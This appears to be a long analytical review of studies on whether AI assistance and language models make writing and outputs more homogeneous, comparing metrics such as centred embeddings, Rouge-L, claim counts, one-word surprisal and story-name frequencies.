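There is a reasonable case for centring the embeddings. The AI-assisted stories were 10–17% longer than the others, and DeBERTa and BGE tend to give longer texts more similar embeddings. Centring is also an established remedy for anisotropy. Someone who knew only the Reddit results might well centre first and believe whatever effect remained.

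But length probably explains only part of the raw effect, because the effect also appears with mpnet, which hardly responds to length. With length controlled, the DeBERTa effect was smaller, at 0.21 standard deviations, and just short of significance (p = 0.06). Centring doesn't remove the influence of length either. For the truncated Reddit comments, centred DeBERTa similarity fell from 0.34 at 10 words to 0.03 at 40, then rose again to 0.32 at 150. The shortest comments cluster in one part of the space and the longest in another, and neither cluster is near the average vector.

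Liu and Shu regard the reversal as an artefact of the rescaling. The two AI conditions contributed two thirds of the pooled mean, and the AI-assisted stories lay closer to it than the others. Subtracting the mean therefore left the AI-assisted stories with shorter vectors, which rescaling stretched more than the rest.

An invented example with vectors of length 1 reproduces this reversal. Two stories by people working alone have the vectors (0.2, 0.15, 0.968) and (0.2, −0.15, 0.968). Each of the two AI conditions has two stories, with vectors (−0.1, 0.1, 0.990) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.990).

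| | Distance between the two stories | Raw cosine | Centred on all six stories | Centred without the five-idea condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.30 | 0.955 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| One AI idea | 0.20 | 0.980 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

The AI-assisted stories are closer together than the other two, but centring the embeddings on the mean of all six stories makes the AI-assisted ones look more different from each other. They lie 0.14 from that mean and the other two lie 0.25 from it, so rescaling magnifies the differences between the AI-assisted stories about sevenfold and those between the other two only fourfold.

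The last column leaves the five-idea stories out of the average. The order flips back, even though neither of the two groups being compared has changed. A comparison of two groups shouldn't depend on how many stories from a third group went into the average, and this is the best reason to distrust the centred result. The real data might not flip back, but the measure would still have this weakness.

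As an alternative, Liu and Shu measured each story's squared distance from the centre of its own condition, without rescaling. The effect was 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations, in the original direction. Subtracting the same vector from every story leaves all distances unchanged, so this confirms that the rescaling causes the reversal. It isn't independent evidence for the effect, because for vectors of length 1 the average squared distance from the centre is almost exactly one minus the mean pairwise cosine. The result was therefore almost bound to match the raw one.

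On balance, the raw result better indicates how close together the stories lie. Centred cosine instead measures whether stories depart from the average in the same direction. Centring could help set aside a genre that all the stories share, but the average should then come from an outside collection of stories, not mostly from the AI-assisted ones. Neither measure shows whether the same plots recur. Finding that out would require labelling the plots or asking readers to compare whole sets of stories.

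### Essays reduced to their key points

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, came closer to comparing ideas. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short opinion essays on ten topics. The writers wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with suggestions from GPT-3 (a base model), and a third with suggestions from InstructGPT (a version tuned on human feedback). Each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays it was used for.

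A language model then summarized each essay as a list of about seven key points. Padmakumar and He compared essays on the same topic using Rouge-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The average score was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. They also clustered the key points and counted how many were distinct. At one clustering threshold, 94% were distinct for essays written alone, 93% with GPT-3 and 88% with InstructGPT.

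Only the essays written with InstructGPT differed significantly from those written alone. Essays written with GPT-3 fell between the other two groups on all of these measures, so GPT-3 may have had an effect too small to detect with 100 essays per group.

The narrowing held at all four clustering thresholds and with BERTScore, which is decent evidence that the result doesn't depend on one metric. The evidence that ideas narrowed is weaker than the term "key points" implies, because Rouge-L compares wording. It would treat "Parents should trust their teenagers" and "Adolescents deserve their family's confidence" as two separate points. BERTScore compares word embeddings and can match some synonyms, but in Tevet and Berant's tests it did much worse than a sentence encoder at separating content from wording.

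The writing software recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could also see which text came from the writer and which from the model. Key points from the writers were about equally similar with both models, while those from InstructGPT were more alike than those from GPT-3. The narrowing therefore came mainly from the model's text. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, nobody could paste the model's text and the stories still converged, so seeing an idea seems to be enough to make stories more alike.

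### Metrics chosen before the data came in

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) registered seven encoders and several word-based scores in advance, to guard against trying several encoders and reporting only the one with the most striking result. They had 200 people write a short story in one experiment and 400 people write a product pitch for a digital camera in another. Half of the participants could chat freely with GPT-5 mini while writing. Independently of AI access, the researchers promised half of the participants bonuses for originality and the other half bonuses for technical quality.

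The table shows how much more similar the final texts were with AI than without it. An asterisk marks a significant increase (p < 0.05). Differences can be compared only within a row.

| Metric | Stories, originality | Stories, quality | Pitches, originality | Pitches, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.043* | 0.062* | 0.030 | 0.117* |
| mpnet | 0.043 | 0.076* | 0.020 | 0.098* |
| Qwen3-Embedding | −0.005 | 0.027* | 0.034* | 0.106* |
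| EmbeddingGemma | 0.031* | 0.044* | 0.020 | 0.060* |
| Style Embedding | −0.033 | 0.164* | 0.186* | 0.202* |
| STAR (style) | 0.059* | 0.067* | 0.052* | 0.072* |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.020* | 0.001 |
| Rouge-L | −0.003 | 0.002 | 0.034* | 0.064* |
| Compression ratio | −0.083 | −0.100 | −0.011 | 0.012 |

Of the 28 comparisons with encoders, 19 show significant homogenization, and only two show a change in the opposite direction. For stories, the word-based scores show no significant homogenization. The compression ratio was lower with AI, which means less repetition, although the researchers tested only for increases.

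Jo and Raghavan think that people who edited AI-assisted stories varied the wording, but the deeper narrative structure and style stayed more alike. The pitches had at most 125 words and a given set of product facts, which left less room to vary the wording. This explanation fits the table, but embeddings mix meaning with style, so the table can't show how much of the remaining similarity is in the plots.

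These are raw cosines, as in the original story experiment. The researchers asked for stories of 250 to 350 words and pitches of 100 to 125 words, so differences in length can explain little of the results.

The effect of the bonuses may also depend on the encoder. For the pitches, the promise of a bonus for originality offset 66% to 79% of AI's homogenizing effect when measured with the four general-purpose encoders, but 8% and 28% with the two style encoders. Perhaps people who wanted to stand out changed what they said more than how they said it. But the margins of error range from 35 to 79 percentage points, so the evidence for this is weak.

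Participants restored much of the variety themselves. Measured with the encoders, the AI's first full drafts were on average 43% more alike than the final texts. Participants promised bonuses for originality kept less of the AI's text but continued to use the tool.

Each text's similarity score depends on all the other texts in its group, so the scores aren't independent. Jo and Raghavan corrected for this by recalculating the group averages with one participant left out at a time. In the earlier studies, Doshi and Hauser used ordinary regressions, and Padmakumar and He used standard t-tests. Both methods treat the scores as independent, so the p-values are probably too small.

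### When only the style narrows

Asking a model to polish a finished text is a different case, because the ideas are already there. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three language models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of scientific papers, all from before ChatGPT. They averaged each text's scores on five features of writing complexity, such as the variety of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words, then measured how much this average varied from text to text.

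The two main prompts were "Rephrase the following text" and a request for the best syntax and grammar. With these prompts, the variance fell significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model, prompt and text type, mostly by between a fifth and a half. With Llama 3 and the grammar prompt, the variance among the abstracts rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111. This increase was reliable by one of the two statistical checks.

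Text length may also contribute. The share of distinct words in a text usually falls as the text gets longer, so a model that makes all texts similar in length could reduce the variance without making the style more uniform.

The main evidence that the rewrites kept the content is the cosine similarity between each original and its rewrite, measured with an OpenAI encoder. It was above 0.95 for 87% of pairs. But OpenAI embeddings can give high cosines even to texts written independently. Doshi and Hauser, who also used them, found an average of 0.83 between a story and an AI idea its writer had never seen. A small check of 20 Reddit pairs is more reassuring, since four members of the research team rated the similarity of information at 2.97 out of 3 on average.

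Even if every rewrite stays close to its original, the set could still converge. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.95 are √(2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.32 apart. If every text moves that far, the cosine between two different texts could in principle change by up to 0.63, which is enough for substantial convergence. There is therefore good evidence that individual texts kept their meaning, but more is needed to show that the collection kept its diversity of meaning. Comparing the mean pairwise distance among the originals with that among the rewrites would test this directly. A narrowing of style alone would fit Su and colleagues' comparison of human and model essays, where the large difference was in style.

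### The average over 19 studies

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found a small but significant homogenization effect. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same body of studies, puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If the similarity scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then about 59% of the time a random AI-assisted work would be more similar to its group than a random unaided work is to its own. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

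The effect was larger when people had to come up with ideas within a narrow subject than in open-ended tests of divergent thinking. The moderator results that de Rooij and Biskjaer highlight include this comparison between tasks but none between kinds of metric. A comparison of metrics would be useful because the stories show that the formula alone can double an effect size and that centring can reverse it. The average of 0.334 therefore partly reflects which measures researchers chose. The meta-analysis defines homogenization as a loss of diversity in meaning, but a metric sensitive to style would also measure differences in style.

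The researchers also found the effect outside the laboratory, in what PsyPost calls "real-world quasi-experiments". Any of these that compare texts from before and after people began using AI are the most vulnerable to changes in text length. The placebo test that revealed the problem with the Reddit result would be easy to run on them, because it only reshuffles embeddings the researchers have already computed.

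## Whether models are growing more alike over time

If language models are growing more alike, people who switch between them for variety will gain less and less from it. Four recent studies compared older models with newer ones, and much of the apparent conflict between their conclusions comes from differences in what each study counts as an item and whose answers it compares. One found that different companies' models are converging, and another found that the claims models make about the world have become more diverse. A third, which examined 25 measures, found that models share meaning but differ in form. In the fourth, a weak trend towards conformity faded once the researcher separated small models from large ones.

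### The gap between models and people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people at a single moment, which provides a starting point. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to models from seven developers. Respondents listed creative uses for an everyday object such as a fork (the Alternate Uses Task); wrote a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before; and tried to name ten words that were as unrelated as possible. Wenger and Kenett joined everything a respondent wrote for one prompt into a single text, encoded it with MiniLM, and calculated mean pairwise distances.

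| Test | Between models | Between people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 0.279 |
| Alternate uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 | 0.142 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 | 0.301 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 0.154 |

The models' individual answers scored about as high as people's on an automatic measure of originality, but they were much more similar to each other than people's answers were.

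The second row keeps only one-word uses, so that shared habits of phrasing can't make the models look alike. This halves the gap, so some of the original gap may come from phrasing, although one-word uses could also be unrepresentative. The remaining gap is around 0.15, about the same as in the ten-word test, where the format is fixed for everyone. That is still large, more than one standard deviation in both cases.

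When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as novel and original as possible and promised them $200 for the best score, the distance on alternate uses rose from 0.459 to 0.576. That closes about two fifths of the gap, which is more than the slight increase they describe. But a prompt that asked for bland, unoriginal answers also raised the distance, to 0.492, so some of the increase may not come from creativity.

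The published version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), reaches the same conclusion, and *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* also reaches it for ordinary requests. In 245 of its 253 pairs of models, the two models were more similar to each other than two people were on average. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models whose output broke down outside English. A trend over time would therefore start from models that are already more alike than people.

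### Distances between companies' models

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, including Wenger, 2026) then applied the same method to 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model listed uses for ten objects and answered the 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat. The researchers sorted the models by release date into nine groups and measured the distance between models from different providers within each group.

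For the alternate-uses prompts, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. For the chat requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To keep companies with many models from dominating the results, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each group. The slope over time was negative in every run for both kinds of prompt.

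So the trend doesn't depend on which model represents a company. It could still depend on the early groups, which contain few models and had the most influence on the fitted lines. And it could depend on text length, because Patel and colleagues also joined all of a model's uses for an object into one text before encoding it.

To see why this matters, suppose that an encoder gives a list the average of the vectors of its items. (MiniLM does average the vectors of the words in a text, but each of these depends on the surrounding words, so it would follow the pattern only roughly.) Suppose also that any two different uses for a fork have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and that two models each list n uses with none in common. The similarity of the two lists is then

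cos = 0.3n ÷ (1 + 0.3(n − 1))

| Uses per list | Uses in common | Distance between the lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.10 |

The lists' average embeddings get closer together as the lists get longer, even though the models never share an idea, because an average of many items mostly reflects the topic. If newer models list more uses than older ones did, the measured distance would fall for this reason alone.

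Patel and colleagues did not control for length, and they name it as a check for later work. Wenger and Kenett's trial prompts give a rough idea of how much length could matter. A prompt that led models to describe each use at greater length gave a distance of 0.427, compared with 0.459 for the prompt they chose. This difference is about a third of the drop that Patel and colleagues found over three years. However, it concerns the length of each use, and the number of uses could matter more.

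There is a second ambiguity, because each model answered each prompt only once. For vectors of length 1 and independent answers, the average distance between two models splits exactly into two parts:

distance between models = average distance within each model + ½ |m₁ − m₂|²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average vectors of the two models' answers. In the multilingual study, the average distance was 0.143 within models and 0.250 between them, so more than half of the distance between two models was variation that each model shows when asked the same thing twice. If newer models repeat themselves more, the distance between models falls even if their typical answers stay as far apart as before. A user who asks several models once each would lose variety either way, but the companies' models would be losing their differences only if the second term, which measures the gap between m₁ and m₂, shrank.

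Outputs from two different models can be nearly as similar as two outputs from the same model. In a small experiment with lists of events, AlgorithmWatch's *Are all LLMs the same?* found that two lists by ChatGPT had 18 events out of 100 in common on average, and a list by ChatGPT shared 14 with one by Gemini.

### Counting claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, came to a more optimistic conclusion by breaking answers into claims. They measured epistemic diversity, which they define as the diversity of claims about the world in a set of outputs. Their procedure has four steps:

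1. Each of 27 models answers 200 requests about each of 155 topics, such as K-pop or the Berlin Wall. The requests come from templates like "write me an essay about" the topic. Every model does this once from memory and once with passages from web pages to draw on, which gives 1.7 million responses.
2. Another language model splits each response into separate claims, three sentences at a time. This gives 70 million claims.
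3. For each claim, MiniLM finds the six most similar earlier ones. A network trained to judge implication then checks whether the new claim implies any of them and is implied by it in return. If so, the claim joins that group, and otherwise it starts a new one.
4. The score is the effective number of groups.

The encoder only proposes candidates here, and the test of implication determines which claims are grouped. Wright and colleagues use this test because embeddings can place contradictory sentences close together. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation have a cosine similarity of 0.94. Grouping the claims by embeddings alone produced less coherent groups, which scored 3.48 out of 5 rather than 4.17. However, about 14% of the claims that the test of implication left ungrouped belonged in a group, compared with 0.4% for grouping by embeddings.

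A fair comparison also has to allow for rare claims. Equal samples would favour a repetitive model, because they capture nearly everything it has to say but only part of what a varied model would. Wright and colleagues therefore estimate each sample's coverage, the probability that the next claim would fall into a group they had already seen:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ ÷ ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

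In this formula, n is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of groups with one claim, and f₂ is the number with two. With 100 claims, 20 groups of one and 10 groups of two, the coverage is 1 − 0.20 × 0.99 ≈ 0.80. They then discard claims at random until every model's coverage on the topic matches that of the model with the lowest coverage.

Measured this way, diversity rose from one release to the next in three of the four model families, all except Qwen. GPT-5 reached an average of 2,621 distinct claims per topic, more than five times as many as GPT-4o, but still fell short of the first 40 Google results for the same topics, which contained at least 3,110. Diversity was higher when models had web pages to draw on, and higher in small models than in large ones.

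The result for small models may partly reflect mistakes, since a false claim counts as much as a true one. Broken programs pose the same problem. Errors are less likely to explain the rise over time, unless newer models get more facts wrong than older ones.

Longer answers are a more plausible reason. Suppose one model gives the same ten-claim answer to every request about a topic, and a newer one always gives the same fifty-claim answer. The newer model's diversity score is five times as high, even though neither model's answers ever vary. The score is still useful because it measures how much a model tells people across many requests, and users of the newer model do learn more. More detail can also raise the score. "Shannon was born in 1916" and "Shannon was born in Michigan in 1916" count as separate claims because they don't each imply the other.

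Wright and colleagues also scored the original responses with MiniLM and average cosine similarity, the method Jiang and colleagues had used. The general rise over time disappeared, and only Gemma 1 and GPT-5 stood out. The differences between small and large models and between memory and web pages also disappeared, although the search results were still the most diverse. Differences in models, topics or prompts can't explain the change, because the responses were the same.

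The researchers attribute it to the coarseness of embeddings. They are probably right, since two essays on the Berlin Wall will have similar vectors whichever facts they mention. Truncation may also contribute. By default, MiniLM reads only the first 256 tokens of a text, roughly 200 words, and the models could write up to 2,100 tokens. If the researchers kept that setting, they compared only the openings of the essays, which are likely to contain the most familiar facts.

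A high count of claims also doesn't show how much is missing, so a model could improve on Wright and colleagues' count for years and still leave out many valid answers. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, define epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model presents to its users. They found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

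### One-word answers

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided both encoders and judges by asking models for one-word answers. The study gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Two answers matched only if they were the same word, ignoring plurals and spelling variants. Parikh had first tried embedding free-form answers, which made Ernie 4.5 look like the clearest outlier in content, but the distance turned out to come from its long-windedness and formatting. When limited to one word, Ernie 4.5 was in the more conventional half of the models.

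Different models often gave the same one-word answers. They named "oak" in 95% of answers when asked for a tree and "hammer" in 95% when asked for a tool. When asked for any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Without the one-word limit, 95% of the answers about trees still named the oak first, so the limit alone doesn't explain the agreement.

Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, which is high if the other models rarely give that answer:

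surprisal = −log₂( (times other models gave it + 1) ÷ (number of their answers + number of different answers) )

Suppose the other models gave 832 answers, 790 of them "oak", and there are 12 different answers in all. "Oak" then has a surprisal of 0.09 bits, and a tree that no other model named has 9.7 bits. A model's score is the average surprisal of all its answers. Scores range from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model.

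Older surveys asked people for examples from the same kinds of category. In 18 of 20 categories, the most common answer was more dominant among models than among people. Its share averaged 69% for models and 36% for people's first responses. Only 31% of people named the oak first when asked for a tree. The people surveyed were American students in about 2004, so a broader group would probably have varied even more. People can also converge when they share a situation. In one exception to the pattern, 66% of the students named the United States when asked for a country, whereas the models' answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others.

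Parikh followed 58 models from six providers. Within each provider's releases, newer models had somewhat lower surprisal (rank correlation −0.27, p = 0.042). After Parikh separated small, cheap models from each provider's largest ones, the correlation was −0.12 and no longer significant.

The trend seems to depend on the provider rather than on model size. Without Anthropic's Claude models, the correlation is −0.42 before separating models by size and −0.40 after. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional even among models of similar size. Claude's larger models first moved towards the common answers and then partly away from them again. Claude Fable 5, for instance, always answered "gouda" for a cheese and "mango" for a fruit. Parikh notes that the idea of leaving Claude out came after seeing the data, so these figures are exploratory. They still suggest that different companies'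 models are moving in different directions, which a single average would hide.

Surprisal has some of the ambiguity of a distance based on one answer, since models that vary their own answers more also have higher surprisal (correlation 0.85). Scoring only each model's most frequent answer ranks the models similarly, so the ranking doesn't depend entirely on this variation.

Some of the growth in conformity may also come from reasoning before answering, which older models didn't do by default. When Parikh switched reasoning off in the 25 models that allowed it, their average surprisal rose from 1.54 to 2.10. People who use the models with default settings see the same conformity whether it comes from reasoning or from training.

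Open models with published intermediate versions suggest why models from different companies produce the same words. In the largest of them, OLMo 3.1 32B, average surprisal fell from 5.88 to 2.44 with supervised fine-tuning, and only to 2.15 with all later training. Some of the first drop came from learning to answer in one word. But the untuned base models already ranked the common answer above its main rivals in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. The shared preference was largely there before tuning, and tuning made the models give the common answer more consistently.

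### Meaning and form

The remaining study, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Hu, Underwood and colleagues, 2026), measures many properties of the same answers separately. According to an AI-written review on the website Pith, the study applied 25 measures to 18 models and found that their answers were alike in overall meaning but differed in vocabulary, structure and the way they address the reader.

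The review also describes a test in which eight annotators rated 90 pairs of texts. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with their ratings of similarity in meaning, while a measure that matches texts sentence by sentence correlated at 0.606. With 90 pairs, the standard 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.23 to 0.57 and 0.46 to 0.72, so sentence matching is likely better, but it is uncertain by how much. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.140 with ratings of similarity in form.

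The review reports that each model's outputs became more similar to one another between 2024 and 2026, but that different models did not become more alike. Of the 21 measures of distance between models that changed significantly, 14 rose. The newer models also differed from the older ones in size and architecture, a limitation that the review says Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Until someone separates these factors, the trend is weaker evidence than the comparison between models at one time.

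### Which disagreements are real

| Study | One item | Whose answers | Releases | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | A whole answer or list | Different providers' models | 2023 to 2026 | More alike |
| Wright and colleagues | A claim | One model's, on one topic | 2022 to 2025 | More diverse |
| Parikh | A word | Each model's against all others' | Five years to 2026 | More alike for four of six providers |
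| Hu and colleagues | A text, scored 25 ways | Within and between models | 2024 to 2026 | Less alike between models on most measures that changed |

The findings of Patel and colleagues and Wright and colleagues can both be true of the same models. Suppose two old models each make 10 claims about a topic and share 4 of them, while two new models each make 50 and share 40. Each new model is five times as diverse as each old one, but the share of claims that the two models have in common has doubled from 40% to 80%. We don't know whether something like this has happened, because Wright and colleagues scored each model separately.

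The conflict with Hu and colleagues may also be only apparent. Patel and colleagues used an encoder meant to capture meaning, which could easily miss a growing difference in form. The two results agree if the seven measures that fell in the newer study mostly measure meaning. If the measures of meaning rose as well, the disagreement is real and would have to come from differences in the models or prompts.

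Claude is a more definite exception. Patel and colleagues' average could fall even if one company's models moved the other way, so their trend and Parikh's reversal can both be correct. But the reversal is evidence against any claim that convergence is bound to continue. The fall in Patel and colleagues' data also ranges from about a twentieth for chat requests to more than a fifth for alternate uses, so no single figure describes how fast models are converging.

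Studies that compare models by ability rather than by date suggest convergence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, which requires no encoder. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance would produce 33% if the three wrong options were equally tempting. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Hatzel, 2026) used human and automatic judgements of narrative similarity and found that the leading models in particular converge on a generic story. Newer models are usually more capable, so both results make growing similarity more plausible, though neither study follows models over time.

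Existing data could settle much of the question. Grouping Wright and colleagues' 70 million claims across models and comparing answers of equal length would show whether newer models from different companies share more claims. For the alternate uses, one could label each use separately, take the same number from every model, and count how many any two models share. Comparing several answers per prompt from each model would then show whether the models are growing more alike or each is repeating itself more.

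## Stories and conversations between models: varied wording, repeated content

The studies of change over time compared separate answers to the same request. In a long conversation, a model also reads what it and others have already written, and it could build on that or keep repeating it. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk to each other without a task. The prompt told each copy it was in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could do whatever it liked. The copies spoke in random order, and each saw the latest messages plus older ones retrieved from a memory. The study tested five models, each in three runs of 1,000 rounds.

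### Conversations that keep adding words

The researchers kept a running count of the distinct words in a conversation. They also embedded each block of ten rounds and measured its cosine distance from the first block. The vocabulary kept growing, but the distance averaged only 0.192 over the last 500 rounds and was no longer measurably rising, a pattern they call semantic collapse.

Part of this contrast comes from the way they counted words. A running total of different words can't fall, even if the speakers never change the subject. Kong and colleagues calculated how many different words would appear if every word were drawn at random from the conversation's overall word frequencies. After 500 rounds the expected number was 3,382 and the actual number was 3,572, so random draws from fixed frequencies would produce nearly all of the growth.

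Measuring variety separately at the start and at the end is fairer. One such measure uses a topic model, which needs no encoder and groups words that tend to occur together into 20 topics. Another is the Vendi Score of ten 16-token text fragments.

| Measure | Representation | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics per ten rounds | Word counts | 2.38 | 1.65 |
| Vendi Score of ten fragments | Embeddings | 7.16 | 6.96 |

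The topic measure fell by 31% and the Vendi Score by only 3%, perhaps because a fragment of about a dozen words is too short to contain much of an idea. Word counts can therefore show the narrowing, as long as they are not summed over the whole conversation.

Text length is unlikely to explain the narrowing. Early and late stretches were about equally long, the fragments were exactly equal in length, and the fall in topics remained after adjusting statistically for length. Topic drift doesn't explain it either, because the conversations moved less from topic to topic over time. The evidence is weaker on the choice of encoder, because all the reported distances come from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Two language models, without access to the distances, rated 200 pairs of stretches for similarity in meaning, and their ratings had rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72 with distance. That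 is good evidence that the encoder was picking up meaning, though adding a second encoder would have been easy.

Length matters more in the comparison with people. In ordinary Reddit threads, comments were 0.327 further from the first comment than models' messages were from their first message. Adjusting for length shrank this gap to between 0.209 and 0.250. In a better-controlled test, Kong and colleagues gave models six questions from Reddit and compared 20,000 tokens of each discussion with 20,000 tokens of the human thread. They cut the text into 100-token pieces and scored 20 pieces at a time. The average Vendi Score was 11.2 for people and 5.0 for models. Adjusting for the larger number of people in the Reddit threads removed about a quarter of that gap.

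During these discussions, the models' score fell by about 0.3 and the people's rose by about 0.5. Both changes are small next to the gap of 6.2. The models had much less variety than people from the beginning and lost only a little more, so little of the gap comes from the decline that "collapse" suggests.

### Thirteen remedies

Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies, mostly in conversations of 200 rounds:

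- different temperatures, a higher length limit, and a decoding method that avoids recent content
- other prompts and personas, no long-term memory, and a more varied selection of memories
- mixed models, models with fewer safety restrictions, and more or fewer participants
- an internal adjustment that makes a model less inclined to agree, and reinforcement learning that rewards diversity
- other software for running the conversation, and unrelated text inserted every 30 rounds

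None of them reliably broadened a coherent conversation. A single model talking to itself levelled off in much the same way, so the exchange between models probably doesn't cause the levelling off.

Two of the failures again show how misleading diversity scores are when a model produces nonsense. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 about 36 times, while its distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Much of the text was gibberish at temperature 2, so we can't infer anything about ideas from either number. A Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning also ended up repeating nonsense, but the nonsense differed between runs, and the distance between runs rose by 0.26, the only significant increase of that kind in the study.

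MiniLM and the OpenAI encoder gave conflicting results for the decoding method. The method penalized any word that would bring a message closer to recent ones, as measured by the model's own internal vectors and by MiniLM. The vocabulary grew, but the average distance between runs in the OpenAI encoder's space halved, from 0.214 to 0.108.

With three runs per model and condition, the tests could easily have missed a real improvement. Running Phi-4 in a framework called AutoGen raised its distance from the start by an estimated 0.20, from a base of about 0.17, but the increase was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The study therefore gives no good reason to rely on any of these remedies, but it doesn't show that all of them are useless.

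### A lighthouse in half the stories

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, compared much smaller units. They gave each of four models five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times per version, and got 20,000 stories. Another language model picked out the characters' first names, their professions and the settings. From the most common of these, a statistical procedure selected 11 words: three names, seven professions and "lighthouse". At least one of the 11 appears in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appears in 51.2% and someone called Elias in 26.5%.

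The 88.3% is high partly because Hamilton and Mimno chose the words for being common in these stories. A list drawn from human stories would fit human stories better. The rates of individual words are harder to attribute to this choice. The table shows them in uses per million words, with contemporary novels for comparison.

| Source | Elias | Mara | Elara | lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 48 | 3 | 9,012 |
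| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10,752 | 1 | 153 | 3,868 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 899 | 10,718 | 110 | 1,328 |
| OLMo 7B Thinking | 893 | 85 | 6,626 | 1,959 |
| Novels | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 5.5 |

Three of the four models each reuse a different name, and all four reuse the lighthouse setting. Comparing only names would show strong repetition within models and much less between them, while comparing settings would show repetition both within and between models.

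A score for the whole text could miss most of this, because the 11 words together make up only 1.4% of the text, or about nine words in a story of average length (640 words). Suppose a thousand such stories each mention a hero called Elias seven times, and an editor gives every hero a different name. The share of the most common name drops from 100% to 0.1%. But each mention belongs to only two bigrams, so the editor changes at most 14 of the 639 bigrams in each story, and Distinct-2 can rise by at most 14/639 = 0.022.

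An encoder that averaged word vectors would dilute the name in a similar way. Real encoders can give some words more weight, and a lighthouse usually shapes the whole story, so an embedding score would probably reflect the setting more than the name. Hamilton and Mimno didn't compute such scores, so we don't know how much the name would be diluted. The word list immediately shows what the stories have in common, which an embedding score wouldn't do even if it reflected the repetition.

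The list also made it possible to look for a source in OLMo's training data, which its developers publish. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used after pretraining contain any of the 11 words. The share is 3.0% in the data for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% for DPO and 10.9% for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that a small amount of data can have a disproportionate effect when combined with powerful tuning methods. Retraining a model without those stories would test this.

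### The same plot under other names

A developer can make the names in a model's stories more varied and leave everything else alone, so name counts can miss other repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) tested a method for choosing names with 20 models in four languages. The method removed up to 95% of the name concentration, but the stories still converged when the models had no starting material. In *Echoes in AI* (2025), 16 of GPT-4's 100 continuations of a Kafka story use a bakery as a landmark. Word counts can detect the repeated bakery, but the paper argues that they can't measure repetition of plot.

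Thennal D K and Hatzel compared story plots directly. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, with two human stories for each, and had ten models write two stories per prompt. An annotator decided which of two stories was closer to a reference story in theme, course of events and outcome. The annotator was told to ignore names, concrete settings, style and length, so moving a character from a lighthouse to a clock shop would make no difference if the events stayed the same.

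Two people judged each of 100 such triplets and agreed on 86%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then tried three automatic methods. In the first, GPT-5 judged the stories directly. In the second, GPT-5 summarized each story's theme, events and outcome, and an encoder compared the summaries. The third used a small model trained on GPT-5's judgements. The table shows how often the two people agreed with each other, and how often each method agreed with them.

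| Reference and candidates | Triplets | Two people | GPT-5 | Embedded summaries | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 86% | 81% | 82% | 77% |
| Model; a person or another model | 28 | 89% | 91% | 88% | 91% |
| Person; two different models | 11 | 73% | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| Model; two other models | 25 | 76% | 68% | 80% | 64% |

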